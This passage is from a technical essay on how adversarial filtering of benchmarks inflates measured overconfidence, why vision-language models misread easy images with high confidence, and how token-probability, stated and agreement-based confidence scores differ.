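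At the other extreme, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The 40% is then a rate across the group of questions, some of which the model always gets right and the rest always wrong. Rerunning the model leaves the 59% error unchanged.

The four models used to filter every question on Humanity's Last Exam were much closer to the second case. When retested on the finished exam, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 got between 2.7% and 8.0% right. Few of their original failures were therefore unlucky runs, so most of the selection effect must remain in the published figures. Humanity's First Exam, where a question is accepted after one failure in 20 runs, should be closer to the first case.

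### Why a panel can make it worse

A panel of several models keeps only the errors that all of them make, and the limit above no longer applies to these errors.

The model with 160 errors made 120 of them at 40% confidence and 40 at 95%. It was more or less guessing on the 120, and a second model may well know some of those answers. The 40 may come from something that misleads every model, such as a question that looks like a familiar puzzle but has one detail changed. If the other panel members get all of the 120 right and miss all of the 40, only the 40 stay in the finished test. Our model's mean confidence on that test is then 95%, even though it is perfectly calibrated on the pool, where its accuracy was 84%.

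A weaker limit does survive. A calibrated model that gives 95% confidence makes one error for every 19 right answers, so a test-maker who wants 40 errors at 95% needs a pool in which the model got at least 760 questions right at that level. In general, each error at confidence $p$ needs $p/(1-p)$ right answers. If the panel keeps $K$ of the model's errors, with mean confidence $m$, and the model gave $R$ right answers in the whole pool, then

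$$R \ge K\,\frac{m}{1-m}, \quad\text{and so}\quad m \le \frac{R}{R+K}.$$

If the confidences vary around $m$, the number of right answers required increases, because $p/(1-p)$ rises more and more steeply as $p$ increases. When the panel keeps every error, $R/(R+K)$ is the model's accuracy, so the limit is the same as the earlier one. When it keeps 40 of 160 errors, the limit is 840/880, or about 95.5%.

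This gives a rough way to check whether a model calibrated on the attempts could have produced GPT-4o's results. About 13,000 of the roughly 70,000 attempts to stump the panel succeeded. On the finished exam, GPT-4o got almost everything wrong, with a mean confidence of at least 82% and possibly as much as 92%.

To be well calibrated with 13,000 errors at 92% confidence, GPT-4o would have needed about 150,000 right answers, more than twice the number of attempts. At 82% it would have needed about 59,000, but only some 57,000 attempts remained, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have got all of those right. If it was right on half of all attempts, the highest confidence consistent with good calibration would be 73% (35,000 right answers out of 48,000, the total including the 13,000 errors). The assumption of half is invented, because Phan and colleagues published calibration results only for the finished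 exam.

The calculation assumes that when human reviewers cut the 13,000 questions down to the exam's 2,500, their choices were unrelated to GPT-4o's confidence. If they had picked its most confident errors, 2,500 errors at 92% confidence would need only about 29,000 right answers, which is possible. Reviewers had no obvious reason to do this on purpose, but they may have done it a little by accident, because an ordinary question with a mistake in its answer key can look like an excellent one that every model got wrong.

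If the reviewers' choices were roughly neutral, I think GPT-4o was overconfident even before filtering, but the filter could still account for much of the published error. With 35,000 right answers, a perfectly calibrated model could average up to 73% confidence on 13,000 questions that it got wrong. It would reach that ceiling only if all the kept errors had about 73% confidence and the panel threw out no errors at that level. The filter's actual contribution was probably well below the ceiling.

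### Models that took no part in the filtering

Another way to look for the filter's influence is to compare panel models with models that were not used to select the questions. Phan and colleagues tested four of each on the text-only questions.

| Text-only questions | In the panel | Accuracy | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 87% |
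| o1 | yes | 7.8% | 84% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

The four models not used in the filter, which included Grok 2, had slightly lower calibration error on average than the four that were, but Grok 2 had the largest error of all eight. If the filter harmed only the models used in it, the other four should have been far better calibrated than this. They may all have been overconfident to begin with, or they may make the same mistakes as the filtering models, in which case the filter selected against them too.

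To illustrate the second explanation, suppose another model is perfectly calibrated on the same 1,000 questions and gives each the same confidence as the first model, but played no part in choosing the 160. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would get about 54% of the 160 right and its calibration error would be zero. But suppose its errors overlap heavily with the first model's. Of the 40 questions it answers with 95% confidence, it gets 20 right, and of the 120 it answers with 40% confidence, it gets only 12 right. Its accuracy on the test is then 20%, its mean confidence is still 54%, and its RMS calibration error is 34%. It shows more than half of the first model's apparent overconfidence, even though it is perfectly calibrated on the full 1,000 questions.

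The overlap on Humanity's Last Exam seems to have been large, judging by the accuracy column. The panel stopped about four in five attempts, presumably in most cases because some panel member could answer the question. If Grok 2's errors had been unrelated to the panel's, it would have scored about as well on the finished exam as on all the attempts. It scored 3.2% on the exam, and it is hard to believe that a leading model of the time would have got only 3% of all the attempts right.

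DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are therefore a limited check. Their errors of 73% and 80% show that panel membership doesn't explain everything, but they don't distinguish ordinary overconfidence from shared mistakes. Shared mistakes are especially plausible for o3-mini because it is OpenAI's successor to o1-mini, which was also on the text-only panel.

DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than o3-mini but had a smaller error, so it must have stated lower confidence on at least part of the exam. By the bounds above, its mean confidence was between 62% and 82%, and o3-mini's was between 77% and 93%.

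### Questions that look hard and questions that look easy

Phan and colleagues argue that a model with low scores should report low confidence. An obvious objection is that the model has no information that the test was filtered. If it answers 84% of the unfiltered questions correctly, and the filter removes that 84%, it still has no basis for reporting confidence below 84%.

The strength of this objection depends on what "questions like these" means. One of the exam's questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model can detect that this is obscure without any information about the filter. Suppose it gets 10% of such questions right when they are unfiltered. If it is calibrated on this kind of question, the earlier proof applies to the group by itself, and its errors there cannot average more than 10% confidence. If the model states 90% confidence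 in its wrong answers to such questions on the exam, either it is overconfident on obscure anatomy or the panel kept an extremely unusual set of its errors.

A question about a photograph of coffee mugs offers almost none of this protection, because models get most such questions right and nothing in the wording shows that this one fooled somebody. If a model answers 98% of simple counting questions correctly, it can be well calibrated on them and still be up to 98% confident in its wrong answers. The same calibration error is therefore stronger evidence of a fault on the expert exam than on a filtered test of everyday pictures.

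ResNet-50 labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, but one picture proves little about whether the model was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated classifier makes 6 errors in every 10,000 answers at that level. If it gave 99.94% to 81,413 pictures, the number Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded for dragonflies, we should expect about 49 errors, and a filter that selects errors would keep all of them. ResNet-50 may well have been overconfident, but to show that, we would need to know how often it was wrong at 99.94%.

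Someone who photographs the mugs and gets a wrong count at 95% confidence is just as misled even if the other 19 counts at 95% were right. The selection effect does change the remedy, though. Lowering a model's confidence scores will help if it is overconfident on the whole pool. If it is calibrated on the pool, lowering every score will make it underconfident on the many pictures it reads correctly, and only a better way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones will help.

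### Comparisons that can tell them apart

The most direct check is to measure confidence before filtering. A test-maker who already runs a panel on every candidate question could also collect confidence scores and keep them for the rejected questions. If a model has no calibration error on the full set of candidates, the selection caused its error on the finished test. The filter did not cause any overconfidence that the model already shows on the full set.

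This need not take much testing. With 13,000 questions accepted and 57,000 rejected, an evaluator could test a new model on a few hundred from each group and weight the results 13 to 57. The rejected questions' answer keys would need to be checked as carefully as the accepted ones', or the comparison would partly measure mistakes in the keys.

Where nobody kept the rejected questions, the next best comparison is between models with equal accuracy on the same test. In late 2026, the second entry on Scale AI's leaderboard got 46.50% right and the third got 46.44%. The margin of error for each is about two points, so their accuracy is indistinguishable. Their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. Accuracy cannot explain this difference, and neither can errors in the exam's answer key, because both models took the same exam. The third entry's figures match those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose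 mean confidence was at least 72% if it was overconfident throughout. The second entry's mean confidence was at most 67%.

Even in this comparison, one model might state higher confidence because it is better on unfiltered questions, yet score the same on the exam because it shares more mistakes with the 2024 panel. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to check that the two models are also about equally accurate on unfiltered questions. For the second and third entries, the gap in error is so large that differences in how many mistakes they share with the panel are unlikely to explain all of it, though they could explain a few points.

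Comparing models of very different accuracy is much less informative. GPT-4o's 89% and the top entry's 39% could occur even if both models were equally confident. Comparing a panel member with an outsider is unfair to the panel member, and how unfair depends on how many mistakes the two share. Comparing two tests is worse still, since each has its own filter and panel.

The same problem arises when a test changes. In September 2026 the exam's makers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated edition, in which they corrected questions and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from a private reserve. Corrected answer keys should lower a good model's measured calibration error, while harder questions should raise it even if the model has not changed. If someone finds next year that models have become more overconfident on HLE-Rolling, researchers should first check which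 questions were swapped, and then whether the same models also became more confident on the questions that stayed.

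## Why a model can misread an image without doubt

A filter can fill a test with questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly, but it doesn't cause those errors. In the mug example, the model had already answered 3 instead of 4 when the test-maker decided to keep the question.

Such an error could start in the vision encoder, which turns the area above one mug into vectors that barely record whether there is any steam. The language model then treats the mug as steaming because mugs of coffee usually are. It correctly counts the other mugs without steam and gets 3. No later step conflicts with that number, so nothing lowers the model's confidence.

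Plenty of evidence shows that models misread easy pictures, and some evidence supports each part of this explanation. There is much less evidence on how confident the models are when they do.

### Errors on easy pictures

The five best models on Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also scored them under a stricter rule, which requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. Under that rule, the five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

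Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. An error is therefore at least about twice as likely on a prompt with an image as on one without. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that 31% of all wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones.

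Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seed questions, which is below the best models' single-try scores on the whole test. The test is therefore better evidence that models make mistakes on easy images than that they make more mistakes than people do. It also measures consistency rather than confidence. A model that fails one try in 16 may have been 60% or 99% confident on that try.

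*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a harder test that appeared in the same month, contains 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to answer each question correctly without help, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. They then filtered the test adversarially by removing questions that models found too easy.

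Each model had three tries at every question, and a question counted as solved if any of the three answers was right. The best of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions overall but only 27.5% of the counting questions. No other model did better on counting, where the lowest score was 4.6%.

In an earlier round of testing, before Su and colleagues updated the results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed the same 461 questions (16%) on all three tries. Among counting questions, the share was 61.8%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain 24 failures on the same question. But the filter removed the questions that models find easy, so these rates don't measure how often a model miscounts objects in ordinary photographs.

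### Detail that the language model may never receive

The language model works from visual tokens rather than the picture itself. In Gemma 3, each token represents a square 56 pixels wide, and a faint wisp of steam might cover a small part of one square. But a token is a long list of numbers that can hold a lot of information about its square, so we can't conclude from the square's size alone that the token leaves out the steam.

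Suppose two photographs differ only in whether one mug is steaming, and the image encoder loses that detail and produces identical tokens for both. Asked how many mugs are steaming, the language model will compute the same probabilities for each photograph. If it answers 3 with 95% confidence and is right about one photograph, it will be wrong about the other with the same confidence. No score computed from those tokens can separate the right answer from the wrong one. Real encoders will rarely produce identical tokens, but the closer the tokens are, the harder it is for any later step to tell the photographs apart.

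An encoder could also keep every detail but attach some to the wrong objects, which researchers call misbinding. Another question in Humanity's First Exam asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. A model might detect that the sign contains green, yellow, white and blue letters but assign the yellow to a neighbouring letter. Its list would then contain only colours that are in the sign, so the list would not look odd.

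*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on lost detail. Its test, ActiveVision, has 85 pictures in 17 kinds of task, such as counting separate patches of grassland or following a rope through a tangle. The researchers designed the tasks so that a short description of the picture would leave out what the answer depends on. For example, twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, and a summary in words can include very few. Programs drew exact layouts, and an image generator turned these into realistic-looking scenes.

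As of July 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, answered 10.6% of the questions correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. Several stronger models have come out since, so 10.6% may no longer be the best score, but the kinds of errors are still informative.

The models undercounted on eight counting tasks, and the shortfall grew as the scenes became more crowded. On three tasks that required following a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and no model completed any path correctly. This looks more like failing to find the path than gradually losing it through carelessness.

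Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures, and it got 2 of 85 right. It got the same score with the pictures but no reasoning. With so few right answers, though, a small benefit from the pictures could easily go unnoticed.

None of this proves that the encoder causes the errors, because the language model may receive the detail and fail to use it. Undercounting could also come from either component. The encoder may merge neighbouring objects, or the language model may fall back on a typical number when a scene is too crowded to count.

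When the models could write code and look at processed versions of a picture, GPT-5.5's score rose from 10.6% to 37.6%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. The pixels therefore contained much of what the models had missed. The gains were largest on comparison tasks, where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. This is consistent with detail being lost between the pixels and the language model, but code also does some of the counting and comparing that the language model would otherwise have to do.

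### Filling in what is usually there

Losing a detail shouldn't by itself make a model overconfident. If a model had learned how often it misses faint steam, it could give 60% confidence on both mug photographs. High confidence requires something that strongly favours one answer. The language prior, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to answers based on the question and its training before using the image, can do this.

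Su and colleagues asked four leading models to copy out the text in a picture with a jagged speech bubble, the kind comics use for shouting. The bubble contained the letters "cirto", but all four models answered "Grito" on all three tries. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout", so it is the word one would expect in such a bubble. Su and colleagues call this error prior substitution.

Bayes' rule shows how a model could become confident in a word that isn't there. The odds of one answer over another, after looking, are the odds before looking multiplied by how strongly the image favours it:

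$$\frac{P(\text{grito} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{cirto} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{grito})}{P(\text{cirto})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{grito})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{cirto})}$$

Suppose "grito" is 1,000 times as likely as "cirto" before the model uses the image, and the visual tokens favour "cirto" by 20 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 1 for "grito", so the model is 98% confident in the wrong word. If the tokens had preserved enough detail to favour "cirto" by 100,000 to 1, the model would have been 99% confident in the right one. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. The two causes therefore work together, because the prior has more influence on the answer when the visual evidence is weak.

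A strong prior is useful because it lets a model read a smudged sign or a word half hidden behind a lamp post. Most speech bubbles that look like they say "grito" really do say it. So even a well-calibrated model could be 98% confident of "grito" on the rare bubble that says "cirto", and an adversarial filter would keep only that bubble, because the model misreads it.

A model can also give a familiar default answer instead of making a comparison. In two of the ActiveVision tasks, the model has to list the places where two panels differ. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged 27% of the real differences and 21% of the identical places, barely better than chance. At medium reasoning effort and above, it flagged nothing, so it missed every difference. The other models missed between 73% and 96% of the differences. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "same" as a safe answer.

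That interpretation is reasonable, but these two tasks have only ten pictures between them, and a model with very low confidence could also answer "none". Without confidence scores, we can't tell whether that answer reflects high confidence that the panels match or low confidence in any answer.

Removing questions that models can answer without the image, as Su and colleagues did, doesn't rule out language priors, because it only removes questions where the prior gives the right answer. With the "cirto" picture covered up, a model might still answer "grito", and the filter would count this as a failure and keep the question. Likewise, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% on ActiveVision without pictures, so guessing earns almost no points there, but the model may still guess when it has the picture.

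### Correct steps from a false description

When asked how many mugs in an image are not steaming, a model that reasons before it answers may begin by listing the mugs and noting which ones are steaming. Later steps can then use that list in the same way as facts stated in the question. If the list wrongly marks one mug as steaming, the model can count the others correctly and still give the wrong answer, 3.

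An answer reached by reasoning from a description of an image is right only if both the description and the reasoning are right, apart from lucky mistakes that cancel out. If the description has a 60% chance of being right and the reasoning has a 98% chance, the model should be about 59% confident in its answer. If it assesses only the reasoning, it will report 98% confidence.

ActiveVision has a good example, from an agent built on GPT-5.5 that could run its own code. It had to count the enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network drawn without crossings, the number of enclosed regions is

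$$\text{regions} = \text{strands} - \text{beads} + 1.$$

The network had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10 regions. The agent's code mistook some of the strands and beads for the texture of the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads. The agent applied the formula correctly to these counts and answered 12. Both answers are believable, so the result did not reveal that the code had missed 10 strands and 12 beads.

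A check can fail for the same reason. Another agent, built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, had to find which two openings of a hedge maze were connected. Its code reduced the picture to a map of walls and corridors, and marked a shadowed piece of hedge as corridor. The agent then checked its path and described it as "never crossing hedge walls", which was true of the map but not of the maze. The check could not reveal the error because it relied on the same faulty map that had produced the path.

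In both cases the code, not the vision encoder, introduced the mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that looking at the intermediate image would have exposed it, but that weak perception kept the agents from noticing. In principle, a model without tools could also recheck the image, since the visual tokens stay available while it reasons. But rechecking won't recover the missing steam if the tokens never recorded it.

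This would explain why extra reasoning does so little for visual questions. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's cost on ActiveVision nearly a hundredfold and its score from 2 right answers to 9. For Claude Fable 5, spending 31 times as much per picture brought no improvement. GPT-5.5's gain suggests that reasoning may help a little, but on 85 pictures most of the differences between settings could be chance.

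Su and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on a few shared failures and found, for example, detailed counts of rings by position in the picture that gave wrong totals. They note that we can't infer from such examples how common the pattern is or whether the reasoning caused the error. Written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### What the confidence scores do

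The results so far concern right and wrong answers, but Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) measured confidence directly in *VL-Calibration*, mostly on mathematical and logical questions about images. They wanted a model to give separate confidence scores for its description of the image and its reasoning, and they first tested how an ordinary model behaves.

The researchers sampled 1,000 problems and labelled by hand whether each response from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, had described the image correctly. The model's visual confidence was high whether it had read the image correctly or misread it. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a model can misread an image without reporting any doubt.

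The model's average stated confidence on a set of mathematics questions about figures fell from 93% to 70% when the figures were removed. Some of the questions may be solvable from the text alone, but probably not 70% of them, because the model got only 49% right when it could see the figures. Its confidence should therefore have fallen much further.

On a counting benchmark, the model answered 92% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was only 0.025, compared with an average of 0.421 across all 13 benchmarks. But its stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.517, almost exactly chance. The average AUROC across the 13 benchmarks was 0.524.

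To find the causes of confident errors, Xiao and colleagues reviewed another 1,000 selected answers and sorted the wrong ones with overall confidence above 0.40. The main type was visual hallucination, in which the model described something that wasn't in the image or misread something that was. Other errors came from flawed logic or from what they call shortcut reliance, in which the model relied on expectations instead of the evidence in the image.

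This agrees with the explanation based on lost detail and priors, with some reservations. A threshold of 0.40 is low, and many of these answers would fall below a 90% confidence cutoff. The review also appears to cover the model after the researchers had trained it to report separate scores, so it describes the confident errors that remained. The categories overlap too, since a reviewer could classify "Grito" either as a misread word or as an expectation that overrode the letters. Logic errors don't fit the explanation at all, because the description can be right even when the reasoning is wrong.

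The same review has evidence that models can detect visual uncertainty. Among right answers with confidence below 0.50, most had an ambiguous or hard-to-see detail in the image, and the visual score was lower than the reasoning score. Ferdous's results on degraded food photographs also suggest this, since token probability identified errors much better than stated confidence did. Models may detect poor image quality more easily than one missing detail in a clear picture. Uncertainty may also often appear in the token probabilities but not in the confidence the model states.

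All of these measurements come from small models. They don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is confident when it miscounts, and accuracy scores can't show that either.

### Errors that repeat and errors that change

Repeated runs give some indirect information about confidence. If a model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, an answer that comes up every time probably has a high probability, and answers that keep changing each have a lower one. Su and colleagues printed three answers from each of four models for four shared failures:

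| Question | Right answer | GPT-6 Astra | Seed-Evolving | Qwen-3.8-Max | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a speech bubble | cirto | Grito, three times | Grito, three times | grito, three times | Grito, three times |
| Where a fox is looking | left | towards the observer, three times | towards the observer, three times | towards the observer, three times | towards the observer, three times |
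| Animal hidden in stripes | panda | cat, cat, tiger | tiger, tiger, fox | cat, three times | tiger, cat, tiger |
| Rings of a given colour | 106 | 56, 78, 121 | 171, 150, 150 | 39, 34, 28 | 20, 18, 16 |

The models' errors on the bubble and the fox are consistent. Su and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the fox's forward-facing head for eye contact and ignored its sideways gaze. As with "Grito", the models all gave the same, more usual interpretation.

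Three identical answers from one model are weak evidence that it answers consistently, because an answer with a probability of only 37% would still come up three times in a row about 5% of the time. The same wrong answer from four models on all 12 tries is much stronger evidence that something in the picture reliably leads to it. But the researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how many errors are the same on every try.

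GPT-6 Astra's three ring counts range from 56 to 121, so no single total can have had a very high probability before the model began to reason. Yet each answer could still have had a high token probability, because doubt that shows up as disagreement between runs can be invisible within any one run. Suppose the written tally comes to 56 on one run, 78 on the next and 121 on another, and the model copies the total into its answer with 99% probability each time. The token probability at that last step would be 99% on all three runs, although at most one of the totals could be right.

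A model can fail a question every time without repeating the same wrong answer. All four models failed the ring question on every attempt, but rarely with the same number. The 61.8% of counting questions that no model solved may include many like it. A user who asked again would see the ring count change and have reason to doubt it, but would still get "Grito" for the speech bubble.

Humanity's First Exam seems to contain mostly errors that come and go. GPT-6.2 Astra, its best model, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and got 92.4% of families under the strict rule, according to Faisal. If the errors were spread evenly over all the prompts, 16 right answers would happen only about 70% of the time:

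$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70.$$

The errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families. At least 7.6% of families contain one, and the error rate across the whole test is 2.2%, so the average error rate within those families is at most

$$\frac{0.022}{0.076} \approx 0.29.$$

The five best models all reached 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in four tries. This suggests that the models can do these tasks but sometimes fail, rather than that one variant in four always fails. The exam's lenient filter favours such questions. The errors are also changing quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress by leading models over the preceding six months.

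If a model gets a question right 71% of the time, a confidence of 71% would be perfectly calibrated, and a gate with a 90% threshold would defer the question. If the model instead reports 98% on every run, the gate accepts the wrong answers along with the right ones. Published accuracy and consistency scores are the same in both cases, so to distinguish them an evaluator would have to record confidence on every run and compare it with how often the model gets that question right. The 461 questions that all eight models failed in Su and colleagues' earlier round would be a good starting point, because they are likely to include both errors like "Grito" and errors like the ring counts.

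## How a confidence score is made and what it misses

Software can score a model's confidence in several ways. It can read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model to rate its own confidence, run the model several times and measure how often it gives the same answer, or train a small classifier on the model's internal states. These scores can differ for the same answer because they use different information.

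Take the mug question again. The model treats one mug as steaming when it isn't, and answers 3 instead of 4. The miscount may be unstable, so that in ten runs the model answers 3 six times and 4 four times. Or it may be steady, with an answer of 3 every time. (All the numbers for the mugs are invented.)

### Token probability

A program that runs the model can record the probability of every token as the model generates it. If the answer is the single token "3", the score is the probability of that token, which might be 60% for the unstable miscount and 98% for the steady one. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Ferdous takes the mean:

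$$c_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token in position $t$. The score needs no extra run, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

The mean depends on which tokens go into it. Suppose the model answers "There are 3 mugs", with probabilities of 97%, 99%, 60% and 99%. The mean is 89%, although "3", the only word that matters, has a probability of 60%. In a follow-up study, Ferdous therefore averages only over the answer and leaves out the line where the model states its confidence.

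The score can also be too low. If a model gives 50% to "3" and 48% to "three", its score is 50%, although it gives that count 98% in total.

Token probability misses any error that the model gives a high probability, such as a miscount it makes consistently. It can also miss uncertainty from earlier in the model's reasoning if the last step only copies a total.

### Stated confidence

A model that states 90% confidence generates that number the same way it generates its answer, by predicting one token at a time. The number doesn't have to match the token probabilities, so the model could write 90% for both the unstable miscount and the steady one.

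A hybrid score is the probability a model assigns to "yes" or "true" when asked whether its answer is right. The score is a continuous value instead of a round number, but it still relies on the model to evaluate its own answer.

Stated confidence is often the only score available for commercial models, because their providers may not release token probabilities. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested stated confidence on GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They used 36 everyday photographs, 29 tricky ones and 13 counting problems, and damaged each picture with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five strengths. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

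When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named the tag on its ear with 95% confidence. With some noise added to the photograph, the model answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the everyday photographs, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy, whatever the type or strength of the damage. Most stated values were between 80% and 100%. Confidence sometimes fell, as it did when blur gradually hid a bridge in Kyoto. Claude eventually placed the scene in Italy, but its confidence never dropped below 60%.

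For the counting problems, the researchers asked each model for a 95% confidence range for the true number. In most conditions, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it. The models' single best guesses were often fairly close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. Out of 208 requests each, GPT-4 Vision declined to answer nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

These counting problems used only 13 pictures and were deliberately close to impossible (one photograph shows between 250 and 280 birds). The models are also several generations old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested newer language models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's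 previous generation. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the gap between Pro and Flash-Lite may come from Pro getting more answers right.

### Token probability and stated confidence compared

Ferdous compared token probability with stated confidence on the same answers, using two small open-weight models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model chose among four labels for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous tested every photograph clean and with six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution), each at three strengths. This made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

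Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows its results on clean photographs and on photographs with the most severe level of each kind of damage.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
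| Reduced resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen made at least one error in 17 of the 19 conditions. Token probability had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 in 13 of those 17. The four exceptions were the three glare conditions and severe low light.

Many of these values rest on very few errors. In nine of the 17 conditions, Qwen made only one or two. Stated confidence had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 under mild JPEG compression, where there was only one wrong answer to rank. The seven conditions with 5 to 13 errors are better evidence. Token probability had the higher AUROC in all seven, with values from 0.85 to 0.97, compared with 0.50 to 0.88 for stated confidence.

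In severe low light, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing among four labels would give. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Token probability also lost its advantage in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.75, which includes the chance level of 0.5. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, with an AUROC of 0.54. A gate using either model's usual threshold would have given little warning that the photographs had become almost unreadable.

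How far accuracy fell is uncertain. In the follow-up, Ferdous reports an accuracy of 0.60 rather than 0.22 for the same Qwen model with the same darkening, and does not explain the difference. Ferdous gave credit in the follow-up for replies that gave only the food's name, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence is also limited to photographs from one dataset, about 100 items per condition, and two small models. Qwen's prompt included an example with a confidence of 85, which may have led it to write similar numbers. SmolVLM produced a usable number in only one of 15 pilot attempts, so its results cover only token probability, with an AUROC anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96.

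The gap between the two scores seems to persist in a larger model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the follow-up, the average AUROC was 0.98 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. In severe low light, where accuracy was 0.80, the AUROC for token probability was still 0.89. Ferdous ran this model at reduced numerical precision, which saves memory. Reducing the precision of the 2-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but cut the AUROC of its token probability from 0.95 to 0.80. A compressed model can therefore be almost as accurate as the original while its token probability is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

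Food photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels are a favourable test, though. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) measured token probability on harder material for six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on questions about whether an object was present in a picture. The range was 0.48 to 0.67 on MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, tends to miss, and 0.49 to 0.61 on HallusionBench, which includes charts and visual illusions.

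The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82, 0.67 and 0.61 on the three tests, so size helped but did not bring it near the 0.98 that Ferdous found on food. Of the three, MMVP is probably the closest to an adversarially filtered test, because its questions target a known weakness. (Some of the lower object-presence scores are shaky, since Zhang had to discard many answers in which Qwen models repeated a meaningless word.)

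Stated confidence typically scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on the object questions. Token probability is therefore often the better measure, but how much better depends heavily on the kind of error.

Zhang also shows six pictures that three models all misread with token probabilities above 99%. The errors include denying that a visible object is there and getting a colour wrong. When Zhang blurred the part of the picture the question was about, the models' probabilities hardly changed. A score computed only from those probabilities can't show whether the picture contributed to them.

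There is less evidence on large commercial models. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) examined the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to four options in questions about video. Both models had low accuracy. Qwen spread its probability more widely when the options were visual than when they were text. Gemini was overconfident with both kinds, with hardly any difference between them. A large model's confidence can therefore fail to drop even on a whole type of question that it is worse at.

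### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to run the model $K$ times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and compute the share of runs that give the most common answer:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{K}\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer on run $k$. For ten runs on the mug question, agreement is 60% for the unstable miscount and 100% for the steady one.

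When the model answers with one token and no reasoning, measuring agreement across repeated runs is a slow way to estimate that token's probability. Agreement is more useful when the model reasons first, because different runs can reach different totals. GPT-6 Astra's three ring counts were all different, so their agreement is only 33%.

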